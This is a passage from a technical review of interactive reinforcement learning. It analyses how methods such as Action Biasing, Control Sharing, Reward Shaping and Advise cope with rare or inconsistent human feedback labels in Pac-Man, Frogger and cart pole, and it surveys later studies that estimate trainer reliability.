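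Control Sharing also fell below the baseline in Pac-Man when the trainer labelled half the moves and was right 80% of the time. The loss, 0.18, is slightly smaller than its spread, so it may not be real. But Action Biasing gained 0.25 from the same labels, and Control Sharing clearly gained nothing. By the earlier estimate, a learner whose actions are fully controlled by the labels at C = 0.8 takes the best action on 57% of visits. This helps in the first few games but holds the learner back once it has become better than the labels.

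### Good labels that hardly help

At C = 0.55, blocked learning is hardly a flaw in the three older methods, because even Advise, which was given the exact consistency, scored only −0.01 and 0.02. Their failure to gain is more of a flaw where Advise gained from the same labels.

In two Frogger tests, Advise gained more than twice as much as any of the other three methods. With rare, perfect labels, Advise gained 0.16, while the others gained between 0.02 and 0.04. With the 80% trainer, Advise gained 0.22, compared with 0.09 for Action Biasing, 0.05 for Reward Shaping and 0.01 for Control Sharing. Reward Shaping was at a disadvantage in this game because its label size was tiny, but Action Biasing and Control Sharing were not.

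In Pac-Man, Action Biasing gained 0.16 from rare, perfect labels, Reward Shaping gained 0.14, and Control Sharing gained 0.01. Tied actions may explain these results better than they explain the large losses, because at L = 0.1 the learner may wait a long time for a label that breaks the tie.

Control Sharing gained at most 0.02 in each of the six conditions with rare or inconsistent labels, although it had been one of the two best methods in Knox and Stone's experiments with competent trainers.

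Action Biasing beat Advise in one condition, Pac-Man with the 80% trainer. Griffith and colleagues explain that Action Biasing relied too heavily on the labels, but the labels were frequent enough to offset this and gave the learner an extra push towards the goal without causing loops. Relying too heavily on the labels can therefore help when most of them are right.

The table suggests that a trainer should give a few correct labels rather than many careless ones. In Pac-Man, every method did better with correct labels on one move in ten than with labels on every move that were right 55% of the time. In Frogger, the same was true of all but Action Biasing, whose two scores were nearly equal. *Improving interactive reinforcement learning* (2019), a separate study with simulated advice, also found that consistency mattered much more than frequency. Advice with a consistency of 0.75 brought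 no significant gain over learning alone, but perfectly consistent advice brought a large gain even when the learner's "obedience", its readiness to follow the advice, was only 0.25.

Both studies used simulated trainers. A person who misunderstands one part of the game but is reliable elsewhere might produce quite different results at the same average consistency. The range of feedback frequencies was also limited. The lowest in Griffith and colleagues' published table is 10%, although one reviewer wanted to see frequencies below 1%, which may be closer to what a person would keep up for 300 games.

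### Would better tuning have prevented the harm?

Griffith and colleagues had tuned the three methods for perfect labels. A simple adjustment might prevent the harm from inconsistent ones, in which case it would be unfair to blame the methods. They tested this for Action Biasing by changing the label size to 500 and 1,000 and comparing the results with a label size of 0, which is the same as having no trainer. They left out Control Sharing because the label size doesn't affect it, and Reward Shaping because of the loops. Each learning curve again averaged 500 runs of 300 games.

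With the 80% trainer, label sizes of 500 and 1,000 could both produce good results in both games, as 100 had. With the 55% trainer in Pac-Man, a label size of 1,000 made the learner perform far below the baseline, and 0 was the best of the three sizes.

A label size of 1,000 is about the difference between winning and losing at Pac-Man, so one fresh label can outweigh almost anything the agent has learned. Action Biasing then behaves much like Control Sharing that always follows the labels. This works when most labels are right but fails when they are nearly random.

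Better tuning could therefore have prevented the harm, but in the worst case only by making the agent ignore the trainer's feedback. A very small label size might have captured a little of the information without the harm, but the researchers report no results for Action Biasing with label sizes of 1 or 10 and inconsistent labels. At C = 0.55, there was little information to capture in 300 games, as the scores for Advise show.

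A designer might try changing b or d instead. In Action Biasing, only the product B · H affects the choice of action, so halving both b and d, which halves B at every step, has the same effect as halving the label size. Changing b and d in different proportions also changes how long a label lasts. With subtractive decay, influence accumulates where labels arrive more often than once every b/d steps, which is 1,000 steps at the researchers' settings. If b falls to 0.1 while d stays at 0.001, the interval shrinks to 100 steps, and influence accumulates in fewer states.

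The obvious remedy for Control Sharing would be a smaller b. At b = 0.1, the agent would follow the labels in 10% of its choices after one label, instead of in all of them. But after ten labels in quick succession, it would follow them in every choice again, whether or not the ten agreed. The researchers didn't test a smaller b, but they said that different settings might have produced better results for the less-than-ideal trainers.

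They also said that giving the three methods the true value of C would not have helped a designer choose the settings, because the settings "only slightly correspond to C". That seems too strong. Their test shows that a label size of 1,000 helps in Pac-Man at C = 0.8 and does great harm at 0.55, so a designer who knew C would at least know whether to raise or lower it. A simple rule would be to multiply the label size by 2C − 1. A size of 100 would stay at 100 for a perfect trainer, and fall to 60 at C = 0.8, 10 at C = 0.55 and 0 for a trainer who guesses. The designer would still have to find the right starting size for each game, because the size is in that game's points, whereas Advise doesn't need this step.

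### A larger Frogger, where the labels expired

The same settings can also make the labels' influence fade too soon. Griffith and colleagues enlarged Frogger to a six-by-six grid with four cars and kept the settings from the smaller game. This time they produced the list of best actions automatically, by running the unassisted learner 500 times, for 50,000 games each, and taking the highest-valued action in each of the 33,360 states it had encountered. The trainer labelled half the moves and agreed with this list 80% of the time.

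The curves for this test average 160 runs of 50,000 games each. Learners using Action Biasing, Control Sharing or Reward Shaping performed much like the unassisted baseline. Advise stayed above the baseline, as it had in the smaller game, so the labels contained useful information that the other three methods failed to use.

A rough calculation shows why. In the smaller game, the frog can be on any of 16 squares and each car on any of the four squares in its lane, which makes at most 16 × 4 × 4 = 256 states. If the learner visited them all equally often, it would return to each after about 256 steps, and a label would still have about three quarters of its influence by the next visit. In the larger game, the average wait would be 33,360 steps, but a single label's influence runs out after 1,000.

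A real learner returns much sooner to states on its usual route than to others, so a label's influence there may last from one visit to the next. In most other states, the influence disappears before Action Biasing or Control Sharing can use the label. Reward Shaping can use it immediately by adding a bonus to the move that earned it, but in Frogger that bonus was a single point.

Slower decay would make the labels last longer. To preserve three quarters of a label's influence over 33,360 steps, d would have to be about 130 times smaller, and each label, including a mistaken one, would then last about 130,000 steps. In states that come up in every game, B would also climb almost without limit as long as the trainer kept commenting. Griffith and colleagues say the designer would have to find new values for b and d by hand, because the right ones depend on the size of the game and on how long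 the underlying learner takes to converge. A designer usually doesn't know the convergence time for a new task in advance.

### The influence counts labels, whether or not they agree

B rises and falls regardless of how strong the evidence is, which causes both the harm in Pac-Man and the blocked learning in the larger Frogger.

Suppose the trainer marks an action "right" and then, on the next visit, "wrong". If every label is equally likely to be mistaken, the two cancel, and the action is exactly as likely to be the best one as it was before. But B has risen from 0 to 2. The consequences depend on the method and on how H stores the labels:

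| Method | If H keeps the latest label | If H adds the labels up |
|---|---|---|
| Action Biasing, label size 100 | The action loses 200 points in the comparison with the others | No bias for now, but one more "right" gives the action a bonus of 300 |
| Reward Shaping, label size 100 | Repeating the action costs 200 points, at first | No bonus for now, but one more "right" makes it 300 |
| Control Sharing | The labels choose every move in this state for the next 1,000 steps | The same, though the labels no longer favour or oppose this action |

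When H keeps the latest label, the order of the two labels decides the outcome. "Wrong" followed by "right" would have given the action a bonus of 200 points instead of a penalty, although the evidence is the same. When H adds the labels up, the two contradictory labels have no effect at first, but they make the next label three times as strong as it would have been on its own.

The gap between the labels' influence and the evidence they provide widens as labels accumulate. The table below shows the expected results after 100 labels on one action, ignoring decay.

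| Consistency | Correct labels minus mistaken ones, on average | B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.8 | 60 | 100 |
| 0.55 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 100 |

At C = 0.55, there is still a 13% chance that most of the 100 labels are wrong, but B is the same as if every label were right.

The three methods also make the opposite error of giving old labels too little influence. If the game and the trainer's standards stay the same, a correct label is as informative after 5,000 steps as it was at the beginning, but by then it has no influence. With a perfect trainer, the methods therefore discard knowledge that was certain. The influence has to fade so that the task's reward can take over, but it fades at a fixed rate, regardless of how reliable the label is or whether the learner has enough experience in that state to do without it.

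A cap on B, such as the one Knox and Stone used in 2012, limits how far the influence can exceed the evidence. B still wouldn't depend on whether the labels agree, so 20 labels that all agree and 20 that are evenly split would both raise it to the cap. A weight based on the number of "right" labels minus the number of "wrong" ones would distinguish these cases. But a surplus of three is nearly conclusive at C = 0.8 and weak evidence at C = 0.55, so the learner would also need an estimate of C.

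## Can the learner work out how far to trust the human?

In the experiments above, Griffith and colleagues gave Advise the true value of C. Nobody knows this value for a real person, so the learner has to guess it, estimate it during training, or limit the person's influence in some other way.

### From a surplus of labels to a probability

Take an action with r "right" labels and w "wrong" ones. If the action is optimal, every "right" is a correct label, with probability C, and every "wrong" is a mistake, with probability 1 − C. The chance of getting these labels is then C^r · (1−C)^w. If the action is not optimal, the chance is (1−C)^r · C^w. If both possibilities were equally likely at the start, Bayes' rule divides C^r · (1−C)^w by the sum of the two expressions. Cancelling the common factors leaves the probability that the action is optimal:

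C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1−C)^Δ)

Here Δ is r − w, the surplus of "right" labels over "wrong" ones. Eight "right" and six "wrong" labels therefore count the same as two "right" labels alone. A surplus of two makes the action 94% likely to be optimal at C = 0.8, but only 60% likely at C = 0.55.

Each extra "right" multiplies the odds by C/(1−C), which is 4 at C = 0.8 and about 1.22 at C = 0.55. Since 1.22^7 is about 4, one net label from the better trainer has about the same effect as seven from the worse one. At C = 0.5 the factor is 1, so the labels have no effect. Below 0.5 the factor is less than 1, so a "right" lowers the action's odds.

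This formula lets several actions in a state be optimal. For their experiments, Griffith and colleagues assumed that the person has a single best action in mind, so a "right" for one action is also evidence against the others. The probability of action a is then proportional to

C^Δ(s,a) · (1−C)^(sum of Δ over the other actions)

Rescaling these numbers to add up to 1 gives each action a share proportional to (C/(1−C))^Δ. With four actions, C = 0.8, and a surplus of two on one action and zero on the others, the shares are 16 : 1 : 1 : 1. The labelled action has an 84% chance of being best, lower than the 94% above because it started with one chance in four instead of one in two.

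Advise multiplies these probabilities by the learner's own and rescales again. Suppose the learner gives one move a 70% chance of being best and the other three 10% each, and the person marks the first move "wrong". Its chance drops to 66% if C is 0.55 and to 37% if C is 0.8. If the learner had given that move a 99% chance, the same label at C = 0.8 would have lowered it to 96%.

Experience can therefore outweigh a label without any fading schedule. The unlabelled actions keep the ranking the learner gave them, so a single "wrong" doesn't create a tie, whereas it can under Control Sharing. If the labels contradict each other, Δ returns to zero and they lose their influence.

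All this depends on the learner's probabilities being realistic. If it becomes certain too early, even a large surplus of labels may not shift those probabilities. Griffith and colleagues describe C as Advise's only input, but they also had to tune the exploration setting of the underlying learner, to 0.5 in Pac-Man and 0.0001 in Frogger. An unassisted learner needs that setting too, so Advise adds no extra tuning, but its results still depend on the setting.

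### What happens if the guess is wrong?

Griffith and colleagues tested Advise with a trainer who labelled half the moves and was right 80% of the time. They set C, the trainer's assumed accuracy, to 1.0, 0.8 or 0.55, and averaged 500 runs of 300 games for each value. With C at 0.55, Advise learned about as fast as the unassisted learner in both games, so underestimating the trainer wasted most of the help. With C at 1.0, it learned faster than with the true value of 0.8.

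One plausible reason that overestimating C helps is that Advise draws its action at random, according to each action's probability of being best. When C = 0.8 and one of four actions has been labelled "right" once, that action has a 57% chance of being best. A learner that always took it would be right that often, but one that draws from the probabilities is right only 39% of the time. Overestimating C moves the draw closer to always taking the most likely action.

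Overestimating C is riskier when labels are rare, because mistakes take longer to correct. Suppose the person mistakenly marks the best of four actions "wrong" before the learner has learned to prefer any of them. If the learner assumes a C of 0.8, it still tries that action about once in 13 visits. If it assumes 0.99, it tries it about once in 300. The person can also correct the mistake by marking the other three actions "wrong", which takes about ten visits if they label half the moves but about 500 if they label one in a hundred. Until then, a learner that assumes 0.99 hardly ever tries the best action, so it has little chance to learn the action's value from the reward.

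Griffith and colleagues say that overestimating C can lead to a worse policy, especially with very infrequent feedback. They still recommend the closest overestimate of the true value, in wording that one of their reviewers had suggested. Their test supports this only for a fairly good trainer who comments often. (The formula also breaks down at exactly 1 if two actions both have a surplus of "right" labels, so a program needs a value slightly below it.)

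### The reviewers' objections

One reviewer of the paper by Griffith and colleagues worried about trainers who deliberately raise their standard, such as one who first rewards a rat for approaching a chain and later only for pulling it. The researchers replied that labels guide exploration in Advise, and that once the trainer stops giving feedback, the learner should learn the right behaviour from its own experience.

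The reply is too optimistic because the labels in Advise never expire. If the person marks an early attempt "right" ten times, then at C = 0.8 the odds in its favour rise by a factor of about a million. To overcome this, either the person must give ten "wrong" labels or the learner must, before counting the labels, rate the action less than one-millionth as likely to be best as the correct one. A learner that estimates these probabilities from 1,000 random draws can't represent a ratio that small except as zero. If the outdated action comes out best in even one draw, the labels make the learner nearly certain of it again.

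The same reviewer asked about states with several good actions. The researchers answered that Advise can use the formula that allows for this, though it then learns less from each label. They added that even if Advise assumes each state has only one good action, people who approve of several good actions will eventually make all of them more likely than the bad ones. This is sound if the actions are equally good, because then it doesn't matter which one the learner prefers. But the experiments didn't test this, since the researchers had changed the rewards to leave one best action in each state.

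When C is near 0.5, the trainer's probabilities are nearly equal for all actions, so multiplying by them has little effect on the learner's ranking. The researchers were therefore right to reject another reviewer's objection that multiplying the two sets of probabilities gives them equal weight even if one source is less reliable. The objection does apply to sources whose reliability is misjudged, such as an overconfident learner or a trainer with the wrong C.

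This reviewer also suggested that demonstrations would make better use of the simulated trainer's knowledge, because the learner could start from a good policy. The researchers replied that criticising a move can be easier than demonstrating a whole game, and that a person may know what to do in only some situations. They also noted that a program can turn a demonstration into labels for Advise.

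Two reviewers considered the games too easy or called them toy tasks. The researchers defended them as a way to isolate the effects of different kinds of feedback. That defense is fair, but it leaves open whether Advise works in tasks too large for a table of labels.

### Does agreement show that a trainer is reliable?

A learner can compare the person's preferences with what it has learned from reward. In *Augmented Reinforcement Learning for Interaction with Non-expert Humans in Agent Domains* (Sridharan, 2011), the learner keeps several of the best policies it has found without human help. It records how well each policy performs and how often that policy chooses the same action as one built from the person's feedback. It then weights the feedback by the average rate of agreement, with better policies counting for more.

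Suppose three Tetris policies clear 100, 80 and 20 lines, and agree with the person's choices 90%, 70% and 10% of the time. The weight on the person's feedback is (100 × 0.9 + 80 × 0.7 + 20 × 0.1) / 200, or 0.74. The program multiplies the feedback by this weight, adds it to the learner's own scores and takes the action with the highest total. It can update the weight after every game, so a tired or bored trainer should lose influence.

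Sridharan tested this with four people who knew little about the tasks. In Tetris, they gave feedback about twice per game on average, and learners with the adjustable weight cleared significantly more lines than unassisted learners or those whose weight faded after each game. In the simulated football exercise, the people deliberately gave wrong feedback about one time in ten, but the assisted players still kept the ball longer than unassisted ones.

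The football result is weak evidence for the adjustable weight. Sridharan didn't compare it with a fixed or fading weight there, and feedback that is right nine times in ten might have helped with any of the three. The Tetris comparison tests the weight, but with no deliberate errors in the feedback.

Agreement between the learner and the trainer is least informative when the learner most needs help. A beginner that picks one of four actions at random agrees 25% of the time with both a perfect trainer and one who guesses. Once the learner picks the best action on 90% of its moves, it agrees with the perfect trainer 90% of the time and still agrees with the guesser only 25% of the time, so it can tell the two trainers apart, but by then it needs less help.

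Sridharan's performance weights don't solve this, because the formula divides by the total performance. Three equally poor policies therefore produce the same weight as three equally good ones if the rates of agreement are the same.

The learner and the person may also agree because they have made the same mistake, or because the learner knows only the actions that the person has steered it towards. And agreement in easy situations raises the weight everywhere, including in hard situations where the two disagree. The weight affects the choice of action only when they disagree.

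### Estimating C during learning

Yamagata, McConville and Santos-Rodríguez (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills*, extended Advise to estimate C for each of several trainers. *Online Feature Selection for Activity Recognition using Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Feedback* (2019) had presented a similar extension. Both use expectation-maximisation, a method for estimating an unknown quantity when some relevant facts are hidden, in this case whether a labelled action is the best one.

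For each labelled action, the program

1. starts with C at 0.5;
2. combines the labels with the learner's own policy to work out P₁, the probability that the action is best;
3. estimates C as the expected share of correct labels, which is P₁ times the number of "right" labels plus (1 − P₁) times the number of "wrong" ones, divided by the total;
4. repeats steps 2 and 3 with the new C until it stops changing, or for a set number of rounds.

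Suppose a trainer has marked a move "right" three times and "wrong" once, and the learner estimates a 70% chance that the move is best. At C = 0.5 the labels carry no information, so P₁ is 0.7 and the new estimate of C is (0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 1) / 4, or 0.6. At C = 0.6 the labels raise P₁ to 0.84, and the next estimate of C is 0.67. If the other actions have no labels and share the same estimate of C, that estimate settles at about 0.72.

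Given the same labels, a learner that knows nothing reaches the opposite conclusion. It gives each of four moves a 25% chance of being best, so its first estimate of C is (0.25 × 3 + 0.75 × 1) / 4, or about 0.38, which falls to about 0.27 with further rounds. Most moves aren't the best one, so a trainer who approves of a typical move looks unreliable. Trust depends on the learner's own experience, as it does under Sridharan's rule.

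Yamagata and colleagues reduce this problem by weighting the estimates from different moves when they average them into a single C for each trainer. An estimate gets more weight if the trainer has given more labels in that state and if the learner's action values there are far from zero. All values start at zero, so states the learner knows nothing about get no weight. This is a crude measure of knowledge, because a learner that has lost many games can have large negative values without knowing which move is best. Yamagata and colleagues say the measure could be improved and that it works only if the values start at or near zero.

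The test of this method used the five-by-five Pac-Man game and eight simulated trainers, whose consistency ranged evenly from 0.2 to 0.9. Each trainer labelled a fifth of the moves. Over 200 runs of 2,000 games each, the average estimate of each trainer's consistency approached the true value. The assisted learner did better than plain Q-learning and better than a version of Advise that set C to 0.8 for every trainer. It learned about as fast as a learner that was given the true values.

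The method can learn from trainers who are usually wrong. It combines trainers by multiplying their probabilities. A "right" from a trainer with C = 0.9 multiplies an action's odds by 9, while a "right" from one with C = 0.2 divides them by 4. In tests with one trainer at a time, a trainer who was right 20% of the time helped about as much as one right 80% of the time.

When the program instead assumed C = 0.8 for every trainer, Yamagata and colleagues report that a wrong value had a "severe impact" on performance. If C is really 0.2, ten labels on the best action produce an average surplus of −6, which Advise, assuming 0.8, treats as odds of about 4,000 to 1 against that action. Advise is therefore not safe by design. It avoided serious harm at C = 0.55 in the 2013 experiments partly because its value of C was correct.

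Multiplying the probabilities also assumes that the trainers make independent mistakes. If eight people share one misconception about the game, the program counts it as eight separate pieces of evidence. The simulated trainers made their errors at random, so the experiment couldn't expose this weakness.

A low estimate of the trainer's reliability may mean that the designer chose the wrong reward. Yamagata and colleagues suggest that a manager who sees a low estimate should check both the trainer and the task's reward, because a competent person will disagree with a learner that is pursuing the wrong goal.

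### Trainers who are wrong only in some places

A single C per trainer doesn't distinguish a person who makes occasional mistakes everywhere from one who is always wrong about one part of the task. In the second case, the good labels elsewhere keep the estimate of C high, so the learner trusts the bad labels just as much. If C is 0.9 overall and the person marks the best action in one state "wrong" ten times, Advise reduces the odds of that action by a factor of about 3.5 billion. Yamagata and colleagues propose separate estimates for groups of states as future work.

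Kessler Faulkner, Short and Thomaz had already worked on this problem in *Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Inaccurate Feedback* (2020). They point out that the quality of feedback can depend on the state and the action, for example when it comes from a vision system that loses sight of distant objects. Their algorithm, REPaIR, uses the task's reward to check the feedback. *Interactive Reinforcement Learning from Imperfect Teachers* (2021) also describes an algorithm that estimates which state-action pairs receive incorrect feedback, along with others for teachers whose attention wanders.

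Estimating C separately for each state and action takes more labels than estimating a single value for the trainer. Even if the program knew all the right answers, it would need about 400 labels to distinguish a trainer with C = 0.55 from one who guesses, by the usual margin of two standard errors. A person who labels every move could supply that many in a few dozen short games if the program pools the labels, but the program might never receive that many for a single action in a single state. Distinguishing C = 0.8 from guessing takes only about 11 labels, so local estimates are more practical for detecting large differences in quality than small ones.

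Larger tasks need a model that can generalise between states. In *Policy Shaping in Continuous State Spaces*, Wei, Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz replace the table of labels with a neural network and treat whether an action is really optimal as a hidden variable behind the labels. In simulations, their method matched or beat the alternatives on average over several settings. *CANDERE-COACH* (2024) reports learning from feedback with up to 40% noise in three tasks, which corresponds to C = 0.6 if 40% of the labels are wrong. The older methods did harm in Pac-Man at values of C close to this, though the tasks and learners are different.

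### Fading the advice without judging it

Policy-invariant explicit shaping makes no attempt to find out whether the advice is good. It works like Action Biasing, but with the long-run discounted total of the advice, which we can call A(s,a), in place of single labels. The learner takes the action with the highest

Q(s,a) + ξ · A(s,a)

where the weight ξ starts at 1 and falls by the same amount after each attempt until it reaches zero.

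Behboudian and colleagues designed the method after finding the error in dynamic potential-based advice, the earlier attempt to turn arbitrary advice into a safe potential. The error had gone unnoticed partly because the original experiments used only good advice. Behboudian and colleagues tested both good and bad advice on the two-by-two grid from earlier, with a discount factor of 0.3 and a limit of 100 steps per attempt.

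At full weight, the bad adviser's points exceeded anything the learner could earn from the task. With the fade set to five attempts, ξ fell from 1 to 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, and reached zero at the sixth attempt. The learner then found the shortest route. With the good adviser and a fade over 50 attempts, it learned only slightly faster than the unassisted learner, because the task was easy. Each result is an average over 50 runs.

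The gain was clearer in the larger tasks. On the 20-by-20 grid, the adviser gave 1 point for each move right or down, towards the goal in the opposite corner, and a fade over 100 attempts worked best of the four tested. In the pole-balancing task, the adviser gave 0.1 points for pushing the cart in the direction the pole was leaning, and a fade over 200 attempts worked best. Behboudian and colleagues averaged their results over 50 runs on the grid and 30 with the pole.

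They conclude that the method is reliable whatever the quality of the advice. That holds for the final policy but not for the reward lost while learning, because they chose the length of the fade to suit each adviser. They also tested bad advice only on the smallest grid, with an adviser that was consistently wrong, which is a different test from a trainer who is right 55% of the time.

Adding up future advice brings back one of Reward Shaping's problems, at least while ξ is above zero. In the two-square loop from earlier, two "right" labels worth 100 points each produce an advice total of 10,000 for each move in the loop. Even at ξ = 0.02, the last step of a 50-attempt fade, this adds 200 points, far more than the 12 points the learner would gain by leaving instead of shuttling. Unlike under Reward Shaping, Q stays correct and the loop ends as soon as ξ reaches zero. But ξ falls only when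 an attempt ends, so a learner stuck in the loop needs a step limit or a lucky random move to get out. Behboudian and colleagues' tasks all had step limits.

### Errors that each approach can handle

Fading eventually helps with almost any kind of error. Estimating C prevents more of the damage before then, but only from errors that its model describes.

| Trainer | Fading the influence | Estimating one C per trainer |
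|---|---|---|
| Often wrong, at random | Full harm at first, none after the fade | Little harm once the estimate is accurate |
| Nearly always wrong | Full harm at first, none after the fade | Helpful once the estimate falls well below 0.5 |
| Wrong about one part of the task | The learner can recover there after the fade | Bad labels keep the trust earned elsewhere |
| Raises the standard over time | Old labels expire | Old labels keep counting |
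| Reliable but rarely comments | Labels may expire before the learner can use them | Labels keep their value |

The fading column applies only if the influence reaches zero, but new labels can keep it high under the eligibility module or Griffith and colleagues' B.

A program could combine the two approaches by estimating C and shrinking Δ over time. If Δ lost 0.1% at each step, the million-to-one odds from ten outdated "right" labels at C = 0.8 would fall to about 160 to 1 after 1,000 steps and 2 to 1 after 3,000. But in the larger Frogger game, many correct labels would again fade before the learner could use them, so the designer would have to match the decay rate to the size of the task, one of the choices Advise was meant to remove.

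## Do the failures recur with real people and larger learners?

Griffith and colleagues simulated a trainer that had a list of one correct move for each state and made random mistakes. Real people make other kinds of mistakes, but they can also recognise a good move that isn't on the list. In two later studies, volunteers who judged or advised Pac-Man learners helped them more than a simulated trainer that always followed its list.

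### Twenty-six volunteers and a video

In *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* (2015), Cederborg, Grover and colleagues tested Advise with 26 volunteers from the campus community. The volunteers watched five-minute videos of games the researchers had played, pressing one key for a correct move and another for a bad one, so they weren't training a live learner. Pac-Man paused after each move, so delayed feedback was hardly a problem. Everyone judged the same moves on the same two boards.

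A Q-learning agent then played 1,000 games with one person's labels, all available from the first game. The table gives the average score over those games, measured with the agent always taking its highest-rated move.

| Source of the labels | First board | Second board |
|---|---|---|
| None | 426 | 354 |
| Simulated trainer | 444 | 372 |
| Volunteers, told nothing about silence | 462 | 413 |
| Volunteers, told that silence counts as "right" | 447 | 371 |
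| Volunteers, told that silence counts as "wrong" | 459 | 410 |

The researchers had expected the simulated trainer to do best, but found that its labels were based on only one winning policy and marked other winning moves as bad. The volunteers could approve of several good routes. Measured against that one policy, the simulated trainer had a consistency of 1, and a volunteer who approved of a second winning route would have scored lower, even though that label helped the learner. Agreement with a single optimal policy can therefore understate how useful a person's feedback is.

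Cederborg and colleagues set C to 0.7 in Advise, assuming that people judge correctly 70% of the time, but they don't report how often the volunteers were right. The study therefore shows that ordinary volunteers were good enough for Advise in this game, but not how many mistakes it could have tolerated. They also note that a person who misjudges a move once may well misjudge it again, whereas the formula treats every label as independent.

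The published margins of error are small, about 1 point on the first board and 4 on the second for volunteers who were told nothing about silence. But the calculation treats 780 learning runs as independent when only 26 people supplied the labels, so the results for another group of people could differ by more than these margins.

Volunteers gave no label for about 30% of the moves. To find out what this silence meant, the researchers told half of the volunteers that Pac-Man would take it as approval and the other half that Pac-Man would take it as criticism. Both groups then judged mirror images of the earlier videos. Telling volunteers that silence would count as approval made their labels less useful. On the second board, it cut the gain over an unassisted learner from 59 points to 17.

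Cederborg and colleagues also varied how the learner interpreted silence. It did better when it counted silence as "right", even with volunteers who had been told that silence would count as "wrong". This may be weak evidence of what people mean by silence, because the learner also did better when every move in the videos was labeled "right" than when every move was labeled "wrong". The recorded moves were better than random ones, so approving all of them helped. If the videos had shown a beginner making mostly bad moves, counting silence as approval could have hurt the learner's performance.

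No group's average fell below the unassisted learner's. But Cederborg and colleagues tested only Advise, so we can't tell how Action Biasing, Control Sharing or Reward Shaping would have performed with the same labels.

Krening and Feigh (2019), in *Newtonian Action Advice*, criticise studies that collect labels offline for ignoring how people react to the learner. In their experiment, people trained two learners live by speaking to them, in a game about rescuing somebody from a radiation leak. One learner used Advise. The other followed an instruction such as "go right" for several steps and repeated the move whenever it returned to those states, until the person gave a new instruction there. It chose its own moves only where it had no advice.

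The obedient learner could earn more reward than Advise and frustrate its trainers less. Krening and Feigh had previously found that people became more frustrated when a learner followed their advice only some of the time, because it seemed to ignore them. Control Sharing also follows advice only some of the time when B is between 0 and 1. A learner that always obeys avoids this frustration, but it keeps following a mistaken instruction until the person replaces it. Krening and Feigh accept that the final policy may be slightly worse than optimal, because they also want people to be able to decide how the learner does the task.

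### Four methods and ten volunteers

Yu and colleagues directly compared four older methods (Action Biasing, Control Sharing, Reward Shaping and Q augmentation) and an adaptive learner that switches between them. They used the five-by-five Pac-Man game and cart pole. A simulated adviser recommended the learner's next action, and its influence fell steadily from 1 to 0 over each run. Each result is averaged over 20 runs, with 30,000 games per run in Pac-Man and 2,000 attempts per run in cart pole.

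| Task | L | C | Result with a label size of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man | 1 | 0.55 | Action Biasing and Control Sharing did better than Reward Shaping and Q augmentation, which only matched Q-learning |
| Pac-Man | 0.01 | 0.8 | Very little difference between the methods |
| Pac-Man | 0.1 | 0.8 | The adaptive learner was much faster than any single method |
| Cart pole | 0.01 | 0.8 | All the methods learned faster than Q-learning |
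| Cart pole | 1 | 0.5 | All four single methods did far worse than Q-learning, and Control Sharing never converged |
| Cart pole | 1 | 0.51 | Reward Shaping did slightly better than Q-learning |

The 2013 ranking doesn't recur in Pac-Man. Control Sharing was by far the worst method at C = 0.55 in 2013, but it was one of the best two here. A likely reason is that C means something different in the two studies. Griffith and colleagues' trainer judged one move as "right" or "wrong", so a C of 0.55 was barely better than chance. Yu and colleagues' adviser picked one of four moves, so random picks would be right only 25% of the time and a C of 0.55 would be well above chance.

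If wrong recommendations are spread evenly over the other three moves, a recommendation at C = 0.55 carries about 0.29 bits of information, roughly 40 times as much as a "right" or "wrong" label at the same C. A learner that always followed the recommendations would take the best move 55% of the time, compared with the earlier estimate of 29% for a learner fully controlled by labels at the same C.

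Cart pole has only two actions, so recommending one rules out the other, and a C of 0.5 means random feedback in either kind of study. The harm recurred in this task, and Control Sharing was again the worst. The run ended just as the influence reached zero, too early to see whether the learners would have recovered.

Random advice hurts Reward Shaping in cart pole even though the bonuses and penalties cancel out on average. The task gives 1 point per step, and the advice adds or subtracts up to 10, so the learner needs a lot of experience to average out the noise. At C = 0.51, the average bonus for the best action is at most 0.2 points per step, while the noise is almost as large as before. Yu and colleagues take the improvement in performance between C = 0.5 and C = 0.51 as evidence that very small gains in accuracy matter. With only 20 runs, some of that improvement may be chance.

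Yu and colleagues also tried a label size of 100 in cart pole. This badly hurt Reward Shaping and Q augmentation, even though the adviser made few mistakes, so they recommend keeping the label size low for these two methods. They conclude that Action Biasing and Control Sharing do far worse than these two when advice is unreliable. The cart-pole results support this, but the Pac-Man results at C = 0.55 suggest the opposite.

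The adaptive learner keeps a score for each method, which estimates how much task reward it earns per game. For each game, the program

1. picks a method at random, favouring those with higher scores;
2. uses it for the whole game and adds up the task's reward;
3. works out how likely each method would have been to make the same moves;
4. moves every method's score towards the reward from that game, with the largest adjustments for the methods that fit the moves best.

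Suppose Action Biasing earns 400 points in one game, and the shares of the fit are 60% for Action Biasing, 30% for Control Sharing and 10% for Reward Shaping. If all the scores start at zero and the learning rate is 0.1, they rise to 24, 12 and 4, so one game provides evidence about several methods.

The program doesn't need the value of C, because it compares the methods by the task's reward. But if all of them do harm, it can only choose the least harmful. In another test, Yu and colleagues added plain Q-learning, which ignores the adviser, to the list. From the 200th attempt, they made the other four methods give wrong guidance, and the adaptive learner detected the change and adjusted. Including plain Q-learning is a sensible precaution, although it may not undo all the damage, because the methods share one set of action values. Bonuses from earlier attempts with Reward Shaping would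 remain in those values after the switch.

Ten volunteers then took the simulated adviser's place and completed five runs each. A run took 60 to 90 minutes, and the volunteers gave advice on only about 1% of the steps, mostly near the beginning. They could slow the game down to think. Because the same push is often right for several steps in cart pole, the program could repeat their last advice when they stopped advising, but it would also have repeated any mistake.

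In Pac-Man, Action Biasing and Control Sharing generally did better than Reward Shaping and Q augmentation, as they had with Knox and Stone's competent trainers. The adaptive learner did best and used Action Biasing most often. In cart pole, the four single methods did only slightly better than Q-learning. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the mental effort of following a continuous task, which leads people to make mistakes. They don't report how often the volunteers were right, so we can't tell from these results how inconsistent real people's advice must be before it does harm.

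As in Cederborg and colleagues' study, the volunteers in Pac-Man did better than a simulated adviser that also gave its advice early. The simulated adviser rarely recommended moving towards the ghost, but people sometimes recommended it to reach food sooner. Early advice also worked much better than advice spread over the run or saved until late. This is a practical advantage for methods that gradually reduce the influence of advice, because people can give most of their advice before its influence fades.

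### Neural networks instead of tables

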